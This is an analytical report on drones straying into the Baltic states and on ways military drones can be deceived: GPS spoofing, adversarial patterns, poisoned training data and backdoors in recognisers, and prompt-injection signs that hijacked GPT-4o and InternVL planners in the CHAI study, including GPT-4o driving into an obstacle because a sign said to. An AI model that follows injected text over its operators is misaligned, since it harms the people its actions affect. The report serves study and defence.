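On 7 May drones entered Latvia from Russia and damaged four empty tanks at a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that firefighters put out a smouldering area of about 30 square metres and that nobody was hurt. Höller says two drones hit the depot, but Latvia's Ministry of Defence, in *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, said it had found debris there and was still looking for the place where a second drone might have crashed.

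The political damage was greater than the physical. Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said such drones must be shot down. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said Sprūds had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned on 10 May. According to the German broadcaster DW, the affair brought down Latvia's coalition government.

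On the day Sprūds resigned, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them. He had made the same accusation in March and said Russia used the incidents for propaganda, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Drone Damages Oil Depot Tanks in Latvia* (2026). Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* reports that Ukraine also says its intelligence services have data confirming deliberate diversion.

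Hours after the Rēzekne strike, Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg (The Moscow Times, *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace*, 2026). Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) summoned a Russian diplomat the same day, denied ever allowing such attacks and said the drones had come from Russian airspace.

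The Russian claim returned after a large Ukrainian attack on the night of 18 October. A Russian drone manufacturer told the state news agency TASS that Latvia and Estonia had opened their airspace to Ukraine and that Latvia had closed Riga airport minutes before the drones flew over. In *Kremlis atdzīvina melus par Baltijas dronu koridoru* (2026), the Latvian investigative outlet Re:Baltica compared this with the timeline. Riga airport had not closed, and Latvia's alert ran from 7:40 to 8:12 in the morning, hours after the governor of Russia's Leningrad region reported the first drones at 1:29.

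By 21 May there had been at least 24 drone incidents in the Baltic states since the start of 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), which says that the true figure is probably higher and that some of the drones were Russian. The incidents continued in August, when a NATO fighter shot down a drone over the Latvian district of Balvi. Latvian officials said Russian electronic warfare had knocked it off course and did not regard it as a deliberate strike on Latvia, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* (2026).

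At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 to 11 November while Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga. One warning to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, but there were no reports of injuries, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reports that NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania.

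### Chosen targets or lost drones?

For these cases to count as hijacking, Russia must have changed what the drones did and also chosen where they went instead.

There is good reason to believe that Russian interference sent the drones off course. They repeatedly went astray during attacks on ports that Russia defends with electronic warfare, and Ukraine, which owns them, blames interference. Ukraine and the Baltic governments would all rather blame Russia than Ukrainian engineering, and a faulty drone or a badly programmed route could explain any single crash. But faults alone are unlikely to explain a pattern that lasted from March to November.

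The evidence that Russia chose where the drones went is much weaker. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia redirects drones on purpose, but it is still an assertion by one side in the war. The public case rests mainly on officials' statements, not on flight logs or recordings of false signals. BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) relays the views of navigation and security experts interviewed by The Telegraph, who described how Russia *may* do it with jamming and false GPS signals. The Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* states as fact that a fake signal misdirected the May drones, but says only that Russian forces "presumably" sent it.

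The crash sites, which include the edge of a village, a lake, fields and a power station chimney in several countries, look like those of lost drones. Plain jamming can produce that scatter, because a drone without satellite signals relies on sensors whose errors grow as it flies. A heading error of two degrees puts a drone about 28 kilometres off course after 800 kilometres, and the routes to Russia's Baltic ports pass near the borders of NATO countries. Russia would have good reason to jam signals around its ports even if those countries did not exist. Drones may also appear to turn towards NATO partly because those that stray in other directions crash in Russia or the sea, where they don't cause a diplomatic incident.

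The experiments also suggest that steering a drone onto a particular depot would be difficult. Russia would have needed to know the drone's true position and planned route, or track it closely, and keep sending false signals until impact 40 kilometres inside Latvia. The Texas researchers struggled to steer their own hovering drone from 620 metres away. Russia's electronic warfare units have far greater resources, but nobody has publicly shown that they can steer a drone onto a chosen target. Pushing drones roughly westwards would be easier, because Russia could shift their apparent positions in one direction without knowing each drone's target.

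Rēzekne is still the hardest case to attribute to chance, because the depot was the kind of target Ukraine had been attacking in Russia. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for uncrewed systems, has suggested an explanation that does not require Russia to have aimed the drones. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he says that long-range drones have AI elements that "look for" the targets they are programmed to find, and that the tanks in Rēzekne resemble targets in Russia. On this view, interference brought the drones to the wrong country, and their software then selected the depot as a target.

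Kairišs based this on the drones hitting the same point. His argument depends on two drones having hit the depot, and early reports disagree about that. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* even dates the crashes to two different days, 7 and 8 May. Two drones could also have hit the same place if they had the same programmed destination and the same false shift in position. It would then be a remarkable coincidence that they hit an oil depot, unless someone had chosen the shift to send them there. Latvia has not confirmed the AI theory, and recovered software or flight data would be the best way to test it.

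On the public evidence, these drones most likely got lost. Drones have been diverted in war, but a deliberate push towards NATO territory is unproven, though plausible, and the idea that Russia selected the depot rests only on arguments from design. There is little sign that anyone took control of the drones. Advance's *The War of Hidden Frequencies and the Baltic Boomerang* likewise concludes that public information points to jamming, spoofing and disrupted routes.

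Russia could benefit from the stray drones without aiming them. Defending its ports helped topple a government in a NATO country, and as long as the cause of a crash remains uncertain, the allies have little basis for treating it as an attack. Latvia's acting foreign minister, Baiba Braže, saw no reason to request formal NATO consultations over the drones.

### Does autonomy remove the weakness?

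One response is to build drones that depend less on radio. Ukraine's defence ministry says it uses AI in its longer-range drones partly to overcome interference with satellite navigation (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) likewise expected that such drones could get around jamming and reduce the need for human operators. The strongest form of the argument is that nobody can send a false order to a weapon without a command link, or a false position to one that doesn't use satellite navigation.

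This is right about orders, as the drones without antennas at Zaporizhzhia illustrate. The gain in security does not depend on anyone keeping a key secret.

A drone that navigates entirely by camera and inertial sensors is immune to false satellite signals. But a drone may use satellites for the first several hundred kilometres and its camera only near the end, so a false position can still determine where the camera starts looking. If Kairišs is right, this is what happened at Rēzekne. A simpler drone lost over Latvia in the same way would probably have come down in a field or a forest, but target recognition could have turned the navigation error into a strike on a fuel depot.

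Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone compare its sources and abort when they disagree. The Texas helicopter shows that a second sensor helps only if the software detects the conflict and uses the right source. Over open water or snow, a camera may capture little that can be matched to its stored pictures, and the drone then has to rely on something else.

The greater drawback is that nobody can correct a mistake. An operator with a working link might see that a drone is over the wrong country and order it to turn back or crash somewhere harmless. Without a link, the operator may not learn of the error until it is in the news, and the people below depend on air defences, which the November night over Lithuania suggests are unreliable. The weapon also relies more heavily on its sensors, so an enemy who can no longer reach it by radio has more reason to try to deceive its camera.

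Drones can also avoid radio without giving up human control. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) credits Russia with being the first to use small attack drones that resist jamming because they are guided through fibre-optic cable. The pilot can still watch and break off the attack, and an outsider can't break into the link by radio. But the drone has to unreel the cable behind it, which rules out flights of hundreds of kilometres like those to Primorsk and Ust-Luga. For flights that long, designers still have to either use a radio link, which an enemy can attack, or give up the ability to recall the weapon.

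## Deceiving the software that recognises targets and plans missions

A drone without a radio or a satellite receiver still depends on its camera, and anyone who can reach the scene can change what the camera records. Trained models can mistake decoys for real targets, and they can also misclassify images that would not confuse a person.

### How a picture becomes a label

A target recogniser receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A picture 300 pixels square becomes 270,000 numbers. The recogniser passes these through many successive layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds the results. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The last layer produces a raw score for each kind of object, which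 the software converts into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then reports the label with the highest score, or nothing if no score reaches a threshold the designers chose.

The confidence score is not the probability that the label is right, and a wrong label can have a high score.

Imagine each possible picture as a point in a space with 270,000 dimensions. Training divides this space into regions, one for each label, and two regions meet at a decision boundary. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately pushed across such a boundary. If *f(x)* is the model's label for the picture *x*, the attacker looks for a change *d*, smaller than some limit, such that

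*f(x + d) ≠ f(x)*

Any wrong label satisfies this condition, so meeting it is enough for an attacker who just wants a tank to pass as something else. An attacker who wants a particular label, *t*, needs *f(x + d) = t*, which is usually harder because the altered picture has to end up in the region for *t*, not just outside the region for the correct label.

Small changes to a picture can fool a recogniser because their effects add up over many pixels. To estimate how far the gap between two raw scores shifts, multiply each number's change by its influence on the gap, then add the results. This is roughly right close to the original picture. Suppose each of the 270,000 numbers has an influence of 0.001 and the attacker changes each by 0.01, which is barely visible on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change pushes the gap the same way, it shifts by 2.7. In a standard recogniser, that turns odds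 of ten to one in favour of the right label into odds against it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift the gap by only about 0.005. A recogniser can therefore work well despite dust or a grainy picture and still fail when someone has calculated the changes.

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes early experiments in which models labelled turtles as rifles and slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. The experimenters edited the bus pictures directly, but an enemy on a battlefield normally has to alter the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. The pattern can be obvious to a person, because the attacker changes a few pixels a lot rather than all of them slightly. It also has to work after printing, and in light and from distances and angles that the attacker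 can't fully predict.

### Altered scenes, poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker can interfere while the weapon is searching for a target or much earlier, while engineers are training the model. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns something false. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and attackers often plant one by poisoning the data.

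| Attack | Access needed | Hiding a target | Choosing a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the scene | The target or its surroundings, and for calculated patterns usually the model or a similar one | Possible, with mixed results | Hard with patterns, easier with dummies and disguises |
| Poisoning the training data | The pictures or their labels, before training | Possible for a whole class of objects | Only by class, such as making trucks count as tanks |
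| Planting a backdoor | The training data or the model, and later the scene | Possible while the trigger is in view | Possible in principle, by placing the trigger |

Attackers can poison training data by giving pictures false labels, or by subtly altering the pictures and leaving the labels correct. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) consider a backdoor with a visible trigger the more plausible threat to armed forces, because a model that always failed on tanks would probably not get through testing. For such a backdoor, the training data includes many pictures in which a certain mark appears with a false label. The model learns to connect the two, but works normally until the mark comes into view.

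A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a mug from different distances and angles, and *BadDet+* (2026) cites others that use a T-shirt or a basketball. Depending on the false labels used in training, the trigger can make the model report objects that aren't there, mislabel real ones or miss them. *BadDet+* also cites evidence that triggers drawn on a computer often transfer poorly to physical objects.

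A drone like the one in the Swedish test ranks everything it detects, so if an attacker hides the most valuable vehicle, the drone may attack the next one on its list. An attacker who knows the ranking and the scene could therefore choose the target without making the software mislabel anything. If the drone instead returns without attacking, it hasn't been hijacked, because the attacker hasn't chosen a new target.

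### Printed patterns outside the computer

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested patterns that someone could print and stick on a vehicle. They measured which colours their printer could reproduce, limited the pattern to the size of a flat panel, and removed detail too fine for a camera to pick up from the air. They then calculated the pattern in a simulator and tried it on a range of models.

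The pattern worked better at close range and from nearly overhead. One of the models it was designed to fool labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Against that model, the pattern succeeded in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, its success rate was 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down and zero at slants of more than 60 degrees. A small attack drone usually makes its final approach at a slant, which would make the pattern less effective, but the pattern would become more effective as the drone got closer.

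Models that draw boxes around objects, as many target recognisers do, were much harder to fool. The pattern made them miss between 3% and 7% of vehicles, and a plain decal of the same size caused at least half as many misses. In the digital tests in Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), calculated patterns cut a detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56% to between 6% and 11%. Random patterns in the same places cut it to between 20% and 40%. Some of the calculated patterns' effect therefore comes from covering part of the scene.

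For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. The decal failed in all 21 pictures that matched the simulated range of heights, compared with a success rate of 12.1% in simulation. This is too few pictures to show that the decal works less well in print, because a decal with a true success rate of 12.1% would still fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. The researchers conclude only that the physical success rate is probably below 13.3%, and they make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

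Attackers did better in a trial with real cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), researchers put printed patterns on and around three cars and filmed them from above. The patterns lowered the detector's confidence by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the conditions. Strips laid around a car worked best in computer tests, cutting confidence by 81%, but outdoors they cut it by 57% for one car and 25% for another, and patterns on the roof worked better. The outdoor figures in Woo and Lee are identical to those from 2021, so the two papers amount to one physical trial.

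Other physical tests have given similarly mixed results. According to Shrestha and colleagues, an earlier team led by Hartnett printed patterns for overhead cameras and concluded that the real threat may be lower than digital work had suggested. But *VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing still hid people from detectors when their pose, distance and angle to the camera changed. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir. The pattern made the drones come close enough to be captured or to crash. This is closer to hijacking than a missed detection is, because the attacker influences where the drone goes.

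### Tests on military-style targets

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied cameras that protect a port from uncrewed boats carrying explosives. The cameras' software belongs to the defender, but like a weapon's recogniser, it has to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Reifschneider trained three detectors on about 25,000 pictures of vessels and digitally added calculated patterns to the hulls of hostile boats.

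When the attacker had the detector itself or a closely related one, the patterns hid the boat in 18% to 29% of attempts. Against a detector of a different design, the rate was 5% to 8%. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 pictures, so small differences between them mean little. The attacker also tried to use the patterns to get the hostile boat labelled as a fishing or pleasure boat, but none of the 420 attempts succeeded.

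This suggests that making a recogniser assign a chosen label is harder than hiding an object from it, at least with this kind of pattern. It also shows how much an attacker gains from having the model. An enemy who recovers a working drone may be able to extract its recogniser and design patterns against it. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone had unencrypted memory, which could make such extraction possible.

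Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a backdoor in software that recognises military vehicles. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small coloured square to some of the training pictures and labelled everything in those pictures as a military truck. If the attack worked, the software would classify a car or a tank as a military truck whenever the square was in view. Mistaking a car for a military truck endangers the civilian driver, because it turns a protected object into a target.

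The attack needed an implausible amount of poisoned data. With 20% of the training pictures poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. The best success rate rose to 39% with 30% of the pictures poisoned, and to 52% with 40%. At the 40% level, the model's overall accuracy score on clean pictures fell from 94 to 72 out of 100, which its owner would probably notice. The models also mislabelled many vehicles when no square was present, so the false labels may have made them less accurate in general without creating a reliable trigger.

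The researchers also built a program that looks for suspicious patches in training pictures. Given one clean and one poisoned military picture, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. The test used only squares of one design and size, and an everyday object used as the trigger would be less conspicuous.

The experiment was entirely digital and used a small data set. Its results make this backdoor look impractical, but the original version of the attack did better on larger civilian data sets, where it succeeded in 49% and 76% of cases with 30% of the pictures poisoned. An attacker who can alter the finished model directly would not need to poison so many pictures.

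### When a planner obeys a sign

Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. An operator can ask the model to find a red car or choose a safe place to land, and ordinary flight software then acts on the answer. These models can handle situations that nobody foresaw in training, but they can also read text that appears in the pictures, which an attacker could use to mislead them.

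That creates a problem that an ordinary target recogniser doesn't have. The model converts the operator's request and the picture into the same kind of internal representation and processes them together, without reliably separating the operator's orders from text that appears in the picture. If a sign in the picture contains an instruction, the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Models that take spoken orders have a similar weakness if their microphone picks up someone other than the operator, because a transcript does not prove who spoke.

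In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how well signs could redirect robots. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL, and used software to search for effective wording and appearance for the signs. They assumed an attacker who could not see inside the model but could send it test questions and knew the instructions the robot's designers had given it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted.

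| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on (pictures) | 0 | 72.8 | 15.5 | 66.4 |
| Drone searches for a police car (pictures) | 0 | 92.0 | 14.5 | 92.5 |
| Ground robot meets an obstacle (printed sign on the obstacle) | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |

In the police car test, the attacker's lettering on a civilian car made the model identify it as the patrol car. The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign on the debris-covered roof said that it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. Signs designed on one set of pictures also worked on new ones, with success rates of 71% for landing and 91% for the car search with GPT-4o.

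The physical test used a small ground vehicle rather than a real drone. Another vehicle was in its way, so it should have stopped. GPT-4o noted in its written reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign said to. The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, and signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

These attacks pass both tests for hijacking more clearly than the printed patterns do, because the attacker decides which roof the drone lands on or which car it follows. If a weapon chose targets in the same way, the lettering on a car could in principle direct a strike. Nobody has publicly shown this on an armed system, and the recognisers described so far in Ukrainian and Russian drones have a fixed list of labels and don't follow written instructions. The case that weapons are at risk therefore rests on reasoning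 about their design, though experiments on other robots strongly support it. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several related attacks, some tested only in simulation and others on real robots.

GPT-4o and InternVL are old models, and current ones may behave differently, but greater ability alone may not solve the problem. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), only the largest open model tested reliably followed instructions hidden in a picture, because it was better at following instructions in general.

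A more promising defence is to compare a sign with the rest of the picture. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a landing test in which an unprotected model chose a roof with people on it because a sign there labelled it safe. With an added check, the software detected that the sign conflicted with the people in view and chose another roof. Making a weapon ignore all writing and symbols would be simpler, but it would then also ignore a red cross on an ambulance, which is supposed to stop an attack.

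### Do such errors undermine human control?

Much of the diplomacy about autonomous weapons rests on the idea that people must keep "meaningful human control" over them. Amoroso and colleagues argue that these attacks threaten that idea. On their account, people control a weapon only if they can predict roughly what it will do and understand why it proposes a target. A deceptive input can take away both abilities, since a weapon that behaved predictably in every test may become unpredictable once an enemy alters the scene. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An attack could bring a weapon that had met this standard under the proposed ban.

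They add that an attacker can corrupt the explanation a model gives for its choice. In one experiment they cite, a model correctly labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky. That explanation would have misled an operator about how the model worked.

They propose keeping people in the decision as a "fail-safe", because no human would mistake a bus for an ostrich. But they acknowledge that enemies can also deceive the tools that advise people. An operator who watches the video can notice that the "military truck" is a school bus, but one who sees only a label and a dot on a map will probably approve the mistake. The commanders in the Swarm Forge trial did reject the white pickups, though no enemy was trying to mislead them.

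The main reply to this argument is that a well-designed system doesn't rely on a single picture. In Reifschneider's port, a pattern that hides a boat from the camera doesn't hide it from radar, so a radar track with no matching boat in the picture is a reason for an alarm. A disguised boat can pass this check, because the camera detects it but labels it harmless. Reifschneider therefore compares the label with the boat's movement. In simulations, a check on how fast a boat was closing in caught 94% to 95% of attackers that were disguised as pleasure craft and heading straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, though indirect approaches were harder to catch. This check and one on the boat's speed together raised false alarms on 4.9% of harmless approaches, and on 12.3% of those by real pleasure craft.

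This is good evidence that a second sensor can defeat many deceptions, but a port can use heavy equipment, watch a boat for several minutes and send a patrol to check a possible false alarm. A small drone can't carry such equipment, and in its final approach it has only seconds to decide. Models that recognise objects in radar images can also be deceived. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that these images are noisy and low in contrast, which makes models more sensitive to small changes than they are with ordinary photographs.

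People are an imperfect check too, and a good physical disguise can fool a human lookout as well as a camera. Reifschneider cites a simulated surveillance exercise in which two-thirds of camera operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices.

Engineers can also make the recogniser itself harder to fool by including adversarial examples in its training. *ARMOR* calls this particularly effective, which qualifies the claim by Amoroso and colleagues that no fix exists, but such training only reduces the weakness. It also often requires a larger model, and small drones already struggle to carry enough computing power.

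If nobody can contact a weapon after launch, these checks have to be in its software. A rule that aborts the strike when the sensors disagree, like the rule for conflicting positions, protects a bus that someone has made to look like a truck only to the camera. But it also gives the enemy an easy way to save a real truck, because a pattern only has to make the sensors disagree to stop the strike. A commander who loses many strikes this way will want to loosen the rule.

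## Misleading a swarm through some of its members

A drone in a swarm acts partly on what the other members report. An attacker can therefore mislead it by controlling or deceiving one of its neighbours, without interfering with its own radio, satellite receiver or camera. Computer scientists call a member that sends false or inconsistent information to the others a Byzantine member. An attacker might create one by tampering with a drone before launch or by capturing one with its cryptographic keys. A drone that works properly has much the same effect if someone feeds it a false position, because it passes that position on to the others.

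### How members agree

Many swarms settle on a position, a heading or the bearing of a target by repeated averaging. Each drone sends its estimate to the neighbours in radio range, replaces its own estimate with a weighted average of those it has received, and starts again. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, write the rule for drone *i* as

*xᵢ(t) = Σ αⱼ xⱼ(t − 1)*

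where the sum runs over its neighbours *j* and the weights *α* add up to 1. If every member is honest, the estimates converge and random sensor errors mostly cancel out.

Suppose five drones flying close together measure the bearing of a distant vehicle. Four report 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, and a Byzantine member reports 60. The average is 20 degrees, about 10 degrees off, which would take the swarm almost 900 metres to one side over five kilometres.

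Under plain averaging, one member that never changes its estimate eventually brings all the others to the same value, so further rounds make the error worse if the Byzantine member keeps reporting 60. When all five drones hear one another and give every estimate equal weight, the honest drones' estimate moves from 20 degrees to 28 in the second round, 34 in the third and 55 in the tenth.

A trimmed average prevents this. Each drone drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Here those are 10, 10 and 11, which average about 10.3 degrees. Later rounds do not change this result.

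The rule fails if the swarm has more Byzantine members than its designers allowed for. With two Byzantine members, the reports might be 9, 10, 11, 60 and 60. Dropping the 9 and one 60 leaves 10, 11 and 60, which average 27. The next two rounds give 38 and 45, so this swarm also drifts towards 60. Dropping two estimates from each end would have left 11, a good answer. To withstand *F* Byzantine members, a rule must drop the *F* highest and *F* lowest estimates, so each drone needs at least 2*F* + 1 estimates to have any left. Trimming cannot help if three of the five drones report 60.

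Trimming also discards correct reports. If only one drone can see that the vehicle has turned off the road, its report is an outlier, and the others drop it. Wardega and colleagues point out that at least *F* + 1 honest members have to observe a change independently before the swarm responds to it. A swarm that guards against more Byzantine members is therefore slower to follow a moving target.

### How many traitors a group can tolerate

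In the bearing example, every drone hears the same false number. A Byzantine member could also report 60 degrees to one neighbour and 10 to another, leaving honest members with different information. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this case as generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. It proves that, without signed messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* traitors, which means four members for one traitor and seven for two.

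The smallest case in which agreement is impossible is a lead drone with two followers, A and B, where one of the three is Byzantine. Suppose the leader orders A to attack, but B tells A that the leader ordered a retreat. If B is Byzantine, A must attack, because honest followers have to obey an honest leader. But the leader may instead be Byzantine and have sent the followers opposite orders. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, B must retreat when the leader is Byzantine, so the two honest followers act differently.

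A third follower solves the problem. Each follower passes on the order it received from the leader, and all of them act on the majority version. This takes nine messages per order. To withstand two traitors in a group of seven, the same method needs 156 messages, a heavy load for small radios. Settling for rough agreement doesn't help, because Lamport and colleagues found the same limit for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

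Signed messages remove the limit. If nobody can forge or alter a member's signature, followers can compare messages and detect a leader that has signed both "attack" and "retreat". Loyal members can then agree however many traitors there are. The tags that protect a command link don't provide this if all the drones share one secret key, because any member could then produce a tag in another's name. Each drone needs its own signing key, and somebody has to issue the keys and cancel a drone's key when that drone is lost.

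A signed report can still be false, so Lamport and colleagues recommend getting any important input from several separate sources. In a swarm, this means having several drones measure the same thing.

The limits also depend on which members can communicate directly. In the smallest group that can work without signatures, every member must have a direct link to every other. With signatures, it is enough for the honest members to be connected to one another, directly or through other honest members. If two parts of a swarm can communicate only through a Byzantine drone, no method can guarantee that they agree. The proofs also assume that every message arrives, which jamming prevents. In the unsigned method, a broken link between two members looks the same as a faulty member, so an enemy who jams a few links uses up part of the swarm's tolerance for faulty members without corrupting any drones.

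### One false position, another drone's crash

The members of even a simple swarm exchange positions so that they can keep their distance from one another. Yao and colleagues simulated swarms in which one member's GPS position was wrong by only 5 or 10 metres. Errors that small look like ordinary GPS inaccuracy, so many defences ignore them.

The researchers tested two published control programs, one that flies a swarm in formation past a single obstacle and one that explores an area with 14 obstacles. They ran 100 missions for each combination of program, swarm size and false shift. An attack counted as successful only if a drone other than the spoofed one crashed or got stuck. No drone crashed in missions without an attack. The table gives the percentage of missions in which the better of their two search tools found a successful attack.

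| Swarm size | Formation, 5 m shift | Formation, 10 m shift | Exploration, 5 m shift | Exploration, 10 m shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 28 | 49 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 drones | 42 | 65 | 87 | 99 |
| 15 drones | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |

The crashes come from conflicting goals in the control program. When the spoofed drone drifts sideways, its neighbour follows to keep formation, and in some positions the pull to follow outweighs the push away from an obstacle. Larger swarms did worse because their members fly closer together.

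These percentages overstate what an enemy could achieve. The search tool could rerun a mission many times until it found a shift that caused a crash, while an attacker in the field would get one attempt and would need to know the route and control program beforehand. The simulations also left out wind, and both programs relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions. The percentages are best read as how often a mission contained a weakness. Such an attack crashes drones but doesn't redirect them to a new target, so it is closer to sabotage than hijacking.

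Agreement rules give no protection here, because every member receives the same false position and the swarm already agrees on it. There are also no outlying reports to trim, since only one drone reports that position. Independent measurements can help. *SwarmRaft* (2025) has members use the distances between them to recalculate doubtful positions. In simulations of 3 to 17 drones, it reports smaller position errors even when nearly half the members were spoofed and also sent false distances. But this method needs an honest majority, and the multi-transmitter attack that Tibaldo and colleagues tested would leave no honest members because it shifts the whole swarm together.

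### When honest drones copy their neighbours

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, simulated a swarm of 500 drones that had to decide whether something, such as a target, was present. Each drone was linked to ten others, and its own sensor was wrong 10% of the time. The drones reported to a ground station, which combined their answers. Because honest drones imitated their neighbours, false reports spread to drones that no attacker had compromised.

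Byzantine members made up between 23% and 47% of the swarm. When they reversed their reports 80% of the time, a majority vote at the station gave the right answer in fewer than 0.3% of cases. With either of two kinds of reputation score, the station was right in fewer than 0.4% of cases. The scores failed because the station judged each drone by whether it agreed with the overall decision, so once most drones were wrong, the wrong ones got better scores. When the Byzantine members reversed only 30% of their reports, every method was right more than 99% of the time.

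The researchers' defence calculates how many honest drones have probably been misled at each moment and interprets the reports accordingly, without trying to identify the Byzantine members. It was right in at least 99.95% of cases under the strong attack. Accuracy stayed above 99% when the station's estimates of the attackers' number and behaviour were off by 20%. The same team's *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026), a shorter article with simulations of 300 to 500 drones, found that a strong attack misled about 60% of honest members while the defence remained almost perfect. The article leaves open how to handle attackers who change their tactics, which is a large gap because the defence works by predicting the effects of a fixed pattern of lying.

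The model is also peculiar in that, even with no attacker present, imitation alone leads half the drones to report the opposite of what they sense. Ren and colleagues attribute this to their imitation rule and say it is not a general defect of swarms that seek consensus. A real swarm that behaved this way would fail its first trials, so their figures are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could mislead a well-designed swarm. The weakness they found in reputation scores is more general, because any score that treats the majority's answer as the truth stops working once the majority is wrong.

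### Members that behave well until it matters

The Byzantine members in those simulations attack from the start. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers insiders that pass the identity check, cooperate for a while and attack later. To detect them, a swarm manager keeps testing members after admission. It mixes real tasks with small trial tasks, such as flying quickly to a given spot, and measures each drone's delay and accuracy. The method assumes that an insider will save energy for its attack and so perform worse.

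If the result is unclear, the neighbours pool their own records of the drone. A drone gains trust slowly through good behaviour, and that trust fades with time. Bad behaviour triggers a "betrayal penalty" that outweighs the trust gained, so a drone can't easily build up enough trust to offset a later attack.

Wang and colleagues simulated 500 drones, 20% of them insiders, and found that their combined defences required fewer resources than the alternatives. They don't report how many insiders the defences caught or how many honest drones they rejected, so their accuracy is unknown. An insider would pass the trial tasks if its controller were willing to spend the energy, and an honest drone with a damaged rotor might fail them.

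### Blocklists and votes to expel

A swarm can also exclude members that it catches sending false reports. In the scheme of Wardega and colleagues, a drone sends out a signed accusation when it detects an impossible claim, for example when it finds nothing at the place where a neighbour reported a target. The other drones can't immediately tell whether the accuser's or the accused's report is false. But if honest drones never make a mistaken accusation, at least one of the two must be Byzantine. Each drone therefore picks out as many pairs of accuser and accused as possible, with no drone in more than one pair, and ignores the observations of both members of each pair.

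The rule silences at most one honest observer for every Byzantine member. In an example with seven robots, two of them Byzantine, it silences four and leaves three as trusted observers. The silenced honest robots still move with the swarm and pass on messages.

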